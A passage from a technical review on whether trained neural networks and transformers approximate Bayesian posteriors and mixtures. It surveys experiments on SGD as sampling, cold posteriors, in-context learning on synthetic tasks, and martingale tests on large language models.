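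Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers and similar systems already learn according to such a prior. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning could reveal that prior, and Kosoy mentions singular learning theory as one interesting approach. This work has low priority in the agenda, partly because academic researchers already give it a lot of attention and partly because a breakthrough could speed up AI capabilities.

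In the agenda, non-realizability is a separate problem, and infra-Bayesianism is one of three approaches to it. Kosoy suggests that the prior might eventually be over laws, which would bring the two lines of work together. But singular learning theory has no counterpart to a law. Each weight setting assigns a definite probability to every observation, so Murphy has nothing to choose. The theorems could describe an infra-Bayesian learner only if they had a new kind of model, in which weights specify credal sets.

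*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists problems from both programmes. One is whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Another is to find a prior of the kind Kosoy describes, so that guarantees apply to agents that can run on real hardware instead of to Solomonoff induction.

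## Experiments comparing trained networks with Bayesian posteriors

The most direct test of whether gradient descent produces networks that resemble draws from the posterior is to compare how often training produces a given function with that function's posterior probability.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it up to a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping once it classified every training image correctly. After each run, they recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They counted two runs as finding the same function if the labels matched on all 100 images. The share of runs that find a given function estimates how likely training is to find it.

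In principle, one could sample the posterior by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that classify every training image correctly. With 10,000 images this would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose posterior is easy to sample. The Gaussian process exactly matches the distribution over functions given by a randomly initialized network with infinitely wide layers. The real network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, which they considered wide enough for a good approximation.

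There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images. The same few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for networks that classified clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD. Some were weaker, perhaps because many of the experiments needed a second approximation to calculate the posterior.

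Their explanation is that a function that takes up more of the weight space will usually also have more starting points from which training leads to it. If these volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the details of training matter little. The match should then be worse when the volumes are less unequal, and Mingard and colleagues tested this by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones:

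| Training labels | Average test error, trained networks | Average test error, Bayesian samples | Training runs that ended in a function found by both methods | Bayesian samples that gave a function found by both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| 20% random | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

With random labels, training still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favoured, but three quarters of the runs ended in functions that never appeared among the Bayesian samples. This was the worst match in the experiments. Mingard and colleagues define their posterior for labels without noise, so the Bayesian learner's assumptions were also furthest from the truth here, which makes this the kind of case that matters most for non-realizability.

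Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs the method needs, so the comparison covers only how networks label 50 or 100 of them. The method also can't measure how often training finds very improbable functions, which include nearly all those that generalize badly.

### Networks that learn new features

In very wide networks, training barely changes the weights outside the last layer. Mingard (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that the match between trained networks and Bayesian posteriors depends on this. An unpublished follow-up in the thesis used a convolutional network, which is designed for images, on small colour photographs. The trained networks and the corresponding Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy but made mistakes on different photographs. The Gaussian process misclassified two of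 the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the networks had learned features that the prior over functions does not capture.

Another experiment in the thesis started training from unusually large random weights. In this setting, a single draw from the posterior misclassified 41% of the test digits on average, while a trained network misclassified 9.8%. A majority vote over many draws would have been wrong about 10% of the time. Training therefore behaved more like averaging over the posterior than like drawing from it once.

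Other researchers have tried to derive the relationship from the training process. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studied SGD with a constant step size, which first approaches a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of these later positions approximates the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that this analysis assumes bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally don't have. They model the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. In this model, the distribution of SGD's positions settles into the posterior modified by an amount that depends on the learning coefficient.

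Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the prediction on small networks that sorted points into two interlocking crescents. SGD ended up in one cluster of solutions more often than expected from the posterior. After the correction, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But the correction includes an adjustable length scale, which they chose by fitting it to the observed SGD results. They also studied image classifiers and language models with up to 33 million weights, but tested only how far the weights drift over time and did not compare the results with a posterior.

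### Cold posteriors

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth et al., 2020) found that averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. This held for both an image classifier and a classifier of film reviews. The posterior draws came from a sampling method based on gradient descent with added noise. If a trained network is like one draw from the posterior, averaging many draws should work at least as well as using the trained network alone.

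The predictions improved greatly when Wenzel and colleagues sharpened the posterior:

cooled posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 gives the exact posterior, while a T of 1/5 counts every data point five times and also sharpens the prior. The image classifier did much better at temperatures below 1/10, and the best range for film reviews was about 0.01 to 0.2.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim about weights. The log loss of an averaged forecast is never higher than the average log loss of the forecasts being averaged, so if SGD drew networks from this posterior, a trained network could not on average beat the posterior's averaged forecast. The argument applies only to the posterior that Wenzel and colleagues sampled, which had a standard Gaussian prior on the weights. Mingard and colleagues kept only functions that fit every training label,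 a rule they describe as a kind of low-temperature likelihood. The two sets of results are compatible if training resembles sampling from a posterior sharper than the exact one.

To investigate why the exact posterior would predict badly, Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling method. On small networks with artificial data generated from the prior, it agreed with a slower and more reliable method, and a temperature of 1 worked best. The true process is among the hypotheses in that test, so if lower temperatures help because of false assumptions, we would expect them not to help here. But the networks were also much smaller, which could explain the result too, since Wenzel and colleagues found that larger networks needed lower temperatures.

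One possible cause is data augmentation (training on flipped and shifted copies of the images), which the usual likelihood does not model properly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports near-optimal performance without cooling and calls the effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". But the film-review classifier used no augmentation and still did better when cooled. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also cites an experiment in which the effect persisted after researchers built augmentation into the likelihood.

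A bad prior, which is a different problem from non-realizability, may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random image classifiers from their prior, each one put nearly all the images into the same few classes. Changing the spread of the prior didn't remove the cold posterior effect, but *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) found that a prior favouring confident predictions could perform about as well as cooling.

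A likelihood that assumes too much noise would be a case of non-realizability. Suppose a learner believes that 30% of labels are wrong when none are, and is choosing between two equally probable rules. An image that only the first rule classifies correctly should be enough to reject the second, but the learner's odds in favor of the first rise only to 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1. At a temperature of 1/5, they rise to 69 to 1. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review article, reports that modelling label noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

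Cooling is the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for false hypotheses, which makes the learner count the data less. Their learner fitted its data too closely, whereas *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only when the posterior fits the data too loosely. Misspecification can cause either problem, so knowing that a network's hypotheses are all false isn't enough to predict whether its posterior will fit the data too closely or too loosely.

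The dispute was still open in 2026. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats both the prior and the sampling methods as possible causes, and notes that removing augmentation does not eliminate the effect in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that learn simple video games using a Bayesian form of Q-learning, where lower temperatures clearly went with higher scores. It also cites a proof that the temperature makes no difference to predictions under certain conditions, including a large amount of data. The proof may therefore not apply early in learning, when an agent has little data and its uncertainty matters most.

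### Sudden changes in a small model

The experiments so far compare the end of training with the posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares intermediate stages of training with it. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in many of the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. No setting of the weights reconstructs the inputs perfectly, so the model is non-realizable, although the paper assumes relatively finite variance to use the free-energy formula.

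A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.069 and a learning coefficient of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a lower loss of 0.048 but a higher learning coefficient of 8.5. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are more. The formula predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed one between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work with realistic amounts of data, at least in a model this small.

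Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the polygons and related solutions that they had identified in the theory. The estimated learning coefficient generally rose as the loss fell. They never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior puts more probability near the hexagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the two may be far apart or separated by parameters with high loss, or that the change is very unlikely at any given step.

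They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training jumps from one type of solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some dataset size. The posterior may also make jumps that training does not. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis holds generally, a theorem about which solution the posterior prefers would not tell us where training stops.

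### Volumes around larger networks

Nobody could train a large language model a million times to count the functions it finds. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from one trained network and estimates the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost the same way. Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in random directions, measure how far they can go before the network's predictions change by more than a small amount, and estimate the probability from these distances.

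Most random directions miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so a simple version of the method can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. They don't know how close this is to the true value, but the method is more likely to underestimate the volume than to overestimate it by much.

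They also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on a separate set of images. It ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained one, which fits the idea that training generalizes well because simple functions take up more volume. However, its volume was the larger of the two for much of training. It fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary validation images and on the separate set also diverged sharply.

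The regret bound in Bushnaq's argument includes a penalty of log(1/v) for a region that makes up a share v of the prior. Based on the Pythia estimate, the penalty would be about 830 million, or 0.008 per prediction over 100 billion predictions. That is small, so a Bayesian mixture over the same weights could in principle predict about as well as the trained model. The comparison is approximate because Bushnaq's bound requires similar predictions on every possible input, while Scherlis and Belrose measured average similarity on a sample of text.

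These volumes cover only the Bayesian side of the comparison. Finding out how likely SGD is to produce a given network would also require measuring how many starting points lead to it, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work. They think training probably doesn't sample from the exact posterior, partly because SGD narrows the distribution of weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior volume.

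Work on transformers often tests theories of the posterior without testing whether ordinary training matches it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), for example, develops a Bayesian theory of how transformers learn to copy earlier parts of their input, and compares its predictions with networks sampled from the posterior by gradient descent with added noise. Agreement here supports the theory's account of the posterior, but networks produced by ordinary training could still behave differently.

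### What a perfect match would imply

If training produced exact draws from the posterior, the theorems about misspecified Bayesians, including the unfavourable ones, would apply to trained networks. With enough data, and under the right conditions, a network would be close to the hypotheses nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But it could be nearly certain to adopt one of two equally wrong hypotheses, or fit wavy curves to data from a flat line. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021), in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, point out that guarantees for an exact posterior no longer hold for an approximation, so the theorems might not apply even to networks that closely match the posterior.

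A single draw from the posterior would also lack some of the mixture's advantages. Suppose a posterior is evenly split between a 40% coin and a 60% coin, and the real coin is fair. The mixture forecasts 0.5 and has an expected log loss of 0.693 on the next flip. A single network drawn from it forecasts either 0.4 or 0.6 and has an expected loss of 0.714. The regret bound limits the mixture's total loss but doesn't guarantee that each draw will do as well. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the low log loss came from averaging many wrong curves, so a network that was just one of those curves would fit badly and lack the low loss.

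None of this would settle how an agent acts. In Aryal and colleagues' simulations of mostly risky worlds, a greedy agent and a Thompson-sampling agent had the same accurate prior and both updated it by Bayes' rule, but the Thompson-sampling agent had about three times the greedy agent's median regret. Bob's steady losses in Gelb's betting game show that correct updating also does not protect an agent from a false assumption about its environment.

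## Experiments on small transformers with a known Bayesian answer

The claim about context concerns a posterior over tasks rather than over weights. Researchers can test it quite directly by training transformers on artificial tasks for which they can calculate the Bayesian mixture's predictions. On tasks like those in training, small transformers' predictions are often very close to the mixture's. On other tasks, only some make the same mistakes as the mixture.

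### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same items, c. Different tasks can produce the same beginning, so the next item x varies. Its probability, m(x | c), is the forecast of the Bayesian mixture whose prior is the frequency of each task in training. If a network gives x the probability q(x | c) instead, its expected log loss after c is

−Σ_x m(x | c) · log q(x | c) = −Σ_x m(x | c) · log m(x | c) + D(m ‖ q).

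The first term on the right is the same for every network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals m. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible expected loss after every beginning. A network's excess loss is its average divergence from the mixture, weighted by how often each beginning occurs in training.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a 40% coin and half from a 60% coin. After three heads, the odds are 3.4 to 1 for the 60% coin, and the mixture's forecast for heads is 0.554. Forecasting 0.6 instead would increase a network's expected loss on the next flip by 0.0043. About 14% of training sequences begin with three heads, so this error adds 0.0006 to the average loss on the fourth flip. The same increase in expected loss after 20 heads in a row would add less than a ten-millionth to the average loss on the 21st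 flip, because so few sequences begin that way.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues credit Ortega and colleagues with showing in 2019 that a fully trained network behaves like this mixture. Xie and colleagues (preprint 2021, published 2022) applied the idea to language models in their proposal about hidden concepts, mentioned earlier. Their guarantees cover long prompts and a particular kind of artificial data.

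### How closely small transformers match it

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested transformers on pairings of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Each sequence revealed a new pairing one pair at a time, without repeating an input. After 15 pairs, five outputs were left, so the mixture gave each a probability of 20%. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings and the training data contained only 100,000, so memorizing those would not have helped. A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average divergence from the mixture of just 0.0008.

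Another of their tasks used a random process with five hidden states. The input began with the process's probabilities, so the network did not have to learn them, but it had to infer the current state from what it observed. The average divergence was 0.0001.

The derivation holds for any architecture, but not every architecture can get close to the minimum. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size did orders of magnitude worse than the transformers. Agarwal and colleagues also gave networks 16 pairs of items and tested whether they could recall the partner of a given item. The transformer was right every time, while an LSTM, an older design that compresses its input into a memory of fixed size, was right 0.5% of the time.

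Wakayama and Suzuki, in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied how the match depends on the amount of training data. They used regression tasks and squared error, for which the best prediction is the mixture's average. A network's expected error then splits into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the mixture's. The posterior variance is the mixture's own uncertainty about the task, which no amount of training can remove. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they proved that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

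m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, and m is the number of features the network learns. The constants d and α describe the size of each example and how smoothly the mixture's predictions depend on the examples. More features allow a better approximation but need more data.

Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory with a standard transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. A formula that included both N and p explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas with only N or only p explained 3% or less. They take this as support for the general trend but not the exact constants. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the Bayesian predictor for the mixture. After a few examples, it also approached the error of a Bayesian predictor that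 knew in advance whether the function was linear.

Feder and Urbanke, in *Learning Source Structure*, asked whether transformers could find structure that the data do not show directly. In their hardest test, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of symbols, one from a set of two and one from a set of eight. Each part of the pair followed its own random process, in which the next symbol depended only on the current one. The assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence, so the mixture had to average over about 259 million assignments. A learner that discovers the pairs needs much less data, because it can learn two small tables of probabilities instead of one large one. The table shows the loss per item after 1,024 items, compared with a predictor that knew everything about the sequence's source:

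| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian mixture over all the assignments | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did no better than a learner that missed the structure, while the larger ones nearly matched the full mixture. A network that is too small or trained too little can therefore behave as if its hypothesis class differed from the one used to generate its training data. Feder and Urbanke changed size and training together, so this comparison does not separate the two effects.

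### What a small average error allows

These tests used new sequences from the same distribution as the training data, so the setting was realizable. Even in a realizable setting, predicting well on average does not guarantee good predictions on every task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how badly a network can do on one task if its total expected log loss is within η bits of the mixture's.

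Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tasks, and one of them always begins with a sequence that no other task produces. After that sequence, a network could give 50% probability to each of two symbols for the next 100 predictions, even though the task makes the right answer certain. This would add 100 bits to its loss on that task but only 0.1 bits to its average loss per training example, because only one example in 1,000 comes from that task. The mixture's regret on the same task is at most about 10 bits.

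If a task has prior weight w, the mixture's total squared error on it is at most on the order of log(1/w), while the network's can exceed this by on the order of η/w. Li and Teng proved that this limit cannot be improved in the worst case. Averaged over the training tasks, however, the excess is only on the order of η. If the mix of tasks changes after training and no task becomes more than C times as common, the average excess is at most on the order of log C + Cη.

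Training controls only the average loss over sequences, so a network can fail to meet the mixture's regret bound on rare tasks while doing well overall. For inputs that training could never produce, log loss does not favour any answer over another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes this point about instructions outside the training data and attributes a network's predictions on them to how its architecture extends what it learned.

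### New tasks and the number of training tasks

A mixture over the training tasks should respond to a new task by settling on the nearest training task, as in Berk's theorem. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers do this. Each task was a list of eight numbers, w. The network was given up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x with the output w · x plus noise, and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution and trained the network only on those.

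They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The first had a prior over only the M training tasks, and it has the lowest possible training loss. The second had as its prior the whole distribution that those tasks were drawn from. It makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while favouring small coefficients.

The two can differ greatly on new tasks. With 64 training tasks, the one nearest to a typical new task would have an average squared error of about 4, compared with a noise variance of 0.25. With 32,768 training tasks, the nearest would still have an error of about 0.8, whereas ridge regression reaches about 0.3 after 15 examples.

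Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the mixture, predicting well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, the networks began to outperform the mixture on new tasks, and the network trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression. That network saw about 3,900 sequences from each training task, so too little training on each task doesn't explain why it differed from the mixture. Its training loss was higher than the mixture's, so it solved new tasks by not fully minimizing that loss.

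The effect of more training also depended on M. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more sequences per task brought the network's predictions closer to the mixture's on the training tasks. Above it, they brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, even though the extra training added no new tasks. When the researchers doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length. The threshold was lower for smaller networks and for networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights.

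Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had simply remembered the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the mixture by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better than the blurred mixture.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) found the same contrast with artificial documents. Each topic was a set of probabilities for 64 words, and a document was 128 words drawn from one topic. A transformer trained on 32 topics matched the mixture over those topics, but on new topics its loss stayed above that of a predictor that ignores the document and gives every word the same probability. With 8,192 training topics, the transformer's loss on both old and new topics followed that of a version of Laplace's rule, which adds one to each word's count and works for any topic.

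### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between fit and complexity to explain why training would produce ridge regression when the mixture over the training tasks has a lower loss. A predictor that memorizes the tasks fits the training data slightly better than a general one such as ridge regression, but it is much more complex because it has to store every task.

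They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictors. The log-odds in favour of the memorizing one are

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is. The last term is a penalty for its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the network's predictions.

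Early in training, the complexity penalty matters most and the network behaves like the general predictor. As N grows, the loss term can overtake the penalty, and the network starts to memorize. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the advantage in loss is smaller, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time before the switch even if ΔL stayed the same. This fits what Raventós and colleagues saw in small networks. With fewer than about 1,000 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the mixture, while with more tasks they did not turn back during training.

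Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and drawing coloured balls from urns. They fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 combinations of setting and network, each with 11 training runs. In regression, the fitted formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also captured the effect of network size. Larger networks behaved as if the complexity penalty were smaller, and they memorized more.

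The formula resembles the free-energy comparison in singular learning theory, which favours a simpler region of weight space until there is enough data to favour a more accurate one. Carroll and colleagues had used that theory in 2025 to explain the same regression results, but without estimating the complexity of each predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues can make numerical predictions because they replace the learning coefficient with a measure based on compression. That measure is a weak point because it predicted too little memorization in three classification settings, where they multiplied the code size of the general predictor by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the model only to sequences from training tasks, so its accuracy does not show how well it would predict answers on new tasks.

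The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that more training only moves the network towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks were approaching both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. They expect many to switch to the memorizing one eventually, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. When Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer, the threshold didn't move, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained with a constant step size often stopped short of full memorization.

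They also disagree about whether to call the general predictor Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it does not use the training tasks as its prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is the right Bayesian answer for the distribution those tasks were drawn from. The network's effective hypothesis class can be larger than its list of training tasks, which matters for non-realizability because a new task outside the list can still be inside the class.

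### Data from outside the whole family

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ridge regression can learn any linear function but not a curve. Feder and Urbanke tested what happens when the data do not follow a rule that all the training tasks share.

The researchers trained transformers on sequences of 64 labels. Each label stood for the same pair of symbols in every training sequence, and the two symbols in a pair changed independently of each other. The exact probabilities were new each time, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorize. In the test, they shuffled the labels. The two symbols, as the network had learned to read them, no longer changed independently, so no hypothesis in the mixture's class was right.

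Feder and Urbanke calculated that the mixture would settle on the best independent description and keep losing 2.237 bits per label more than a predictor that knew the true source. After 1,024 labels, the mixture's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. The match was less exact earlier in the sequence. After 32 labels, a two-layer network's loss differed from the mixture's by about 0.2 bits. A learner that treated the 64 labels as unrelated would have learned much more slowly at first but could eventually have learned the shuffled source.

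In another test, both parts of the pair switched to new probabilities after 256 labels, although the sources in training never changed partway through. The mixture still uses the old data to estimate the current source, so it adapts slowly, much like the learner that assumes a fixed coin and sees runs of doubling length. The transformer's loss jumped and then declined, closely matching the mixture's. At label 1,024, its loss was still 0.35 bits per label higher than it would have been without the change.

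Every training sequence had new parameters, so these networks saw as much variety as possible, but they still made the mixture's mistakes. Variety within a family of tasks can help a network generalize beyond the particular tasks it saw, but it does not reward learning about other families.

Wakayama and Suzuki proved that if the inputs change but the tasks stay the same, the Bayes gap grows by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new inputs. They assumed that the predictions of both the mixture and the network don't change too sharply with the input.

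### Training on random programs

If a network's hypothesis class comes from its training tasks, one way to widen it is to train on a very broad family of tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random computer programs. Solomonoff induction is the mixture over all programs, so a perfect predictor for such data would approximate it. They proved that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of unlimited data, running time and program length, if the network can represent the perfect predictor and training can find it. They describe these two assumptions about the network and its training as unrealistic.

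The programs used a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and printed up to 256 symbols. Since Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, based on the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that had produced each sequence. All the networks had a loss below this bound, although they were never given the programs. But the bound is loose, so a loss below it does not show that a network was close to Solomonoff induction.

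A more exact test used sequences from sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm computes the Bayesian mixture over these sources, and the largest transformers matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers did badly, while the LSTMs continued to do well. The mixture still works well on longer sequences, so this failure comes from the transformer and not from its hypothesis class.

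The transformers trained on random programs also did a little better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing a string. This is some evidence that broader training data can produce a broader hypothesis class, but Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

Li and Teng show how hard it would be to get such a guarantee from a low average loss. A program's weight halves with each extra bit, so a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If a network's total loss were within 0.1 bits of the mixture's on average, this would only limit its total squared error on that program to around 100,000, which is no restriction on a sequence of 256 symbols.

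### Which mistakes a network inherits

The results suggest that the network trained equally on 40% and 60% coins will still predict as a specialist in those two coins when it sees fair flips, because memorizing only two tasks carries a small complexity penalty. Feder and Urbanke trained a similar network on coins that landed heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. Over 256 flips of the 20% and 80% coins, the specialized network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the corresponding mixtures was 2.290 bits. The network therefore learned to specialize even though the advantage was less than 0.01 bits per flip.

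A network trained on the 40% and 60% coins would probably specialize too, and would then switch between the two wrong coins as the mixture does, at least on inputs of up to about 100 flips. Adding a few thousand other biases to the training data would remove this mistake, because the mixture would then approximate Laplace's rule. A network might also learn that rule before memorizing all the biases. Neither would help with runs of doubling length. To predict those, the network would need to train on sequences with long runs or changing biases, or have some other reason to learn a rule that covers them.

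The same reasoning applies to rules that hold for only part of the data. If a network trained on the two earlier hypotheses about odd and even bits matched the mixture, it would never give the next even bit more than a 2/3 chance of being 0 during a run of zeros. Ten pairs of zeros turn up in about one training sequence in 1,000, often enough for training to enforce that answer to some extent. If the training data also included sequences in which every bit is 0, the mixture would soon become confident, and training would push the network to do the same. Li and Teng make a related case for adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks. Raising a task's share of the training data from one in a million to one in 1,000 lowers their upper bound on the extra error about 1,000-fold, provided the network's average gap to the mixture stays the same.

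## Tests on large language models

Nobody can calculate the right Bayesian mixture for ordinary text, so researchers test large language models for properties that a Bayesian predictor must have. They have also used data from random programs to test the link with Solomonoff induction.

### The martingale test

Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. It has no reason to expect the 20th flip from now to differ from the next one, so its forecasts for the two must be equal:

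P(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n + k is heads | first n flips), for every k.

Researchers estimate the right-hand side by sampling the intermediate flips one at a time from the language model's own forecasts, then averaging the resulting forecasts over many such continuations. The sampled flips contain no new information about the coin, so they should not change the forecast on average. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

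Laplace's rule passes the test. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. If it samples a head, the next forecast is 9/13, and if it samples a tail, 8/13. The average is 2/3 · 9/13 + 1/3 · 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before.

A predictor that squares the odds from Laplace's rule fails. After the same ten flips, its odds for heads are 4 to 1, or 80%. One sampled flip moves the forecast to 83.5% or 71.9%, and the average, weighted by how often it samples each, is 81.2% instead of 80%. The predictor treats its own exaggerated guesses as evidence. If it samples for long enough, each continuation ends up nearly all heads or nearly all tails.

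The test applies only to a learner that is sure the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, suppose a Bayesian gives 99% probability to a coin of unknown bias and 1% to a machine that strictly alternates, starting with heads. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, the machine's posterior probability is 59%, so the Bayesian gives heads a 79% chance on the next flip and a 21% chance on the one after that. This learner fails the test badly even though it updates perfectly. Language models were trained on many lists in which order matters, so a failure may mean only that the model's hypothesis class is wider than the test assumes.

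### Violations in models from 2020 to 2023

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion weights each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These models are now several generations old. The data were coin flips, numbers scattered around a fixed average, and short descriptions of whether a patient had a certain symptom and a certain disease. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian learner and recorded the range of results it produced by chance.

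| Data | Items in the prompt | Items sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers scattered around −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown |

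GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian predictions in other versions of the task with scattered numbers. On the coins, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) may be responsible, because both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received it.

The tests also measured each model's uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from each sampled continuation and checking how widely the estimates spread. For a Bayesian, the spread should roughly halve when the prompt contains four times as many flips. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian pattern.

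Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out an exact match with a Bayesian who ignores order, but they are weaker evidence against an approximate match, because with enough samples even a slight drift is larger than chance would explain. Falck and colleagues also point out that the test is harder to pass on long continuations, because a small chance of going off track at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per step, 22% of continuations would go wrong within 25 steps and 63% within 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers, but violations remained in the tasks with scattered numbers and patients.

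### How much the violations cost

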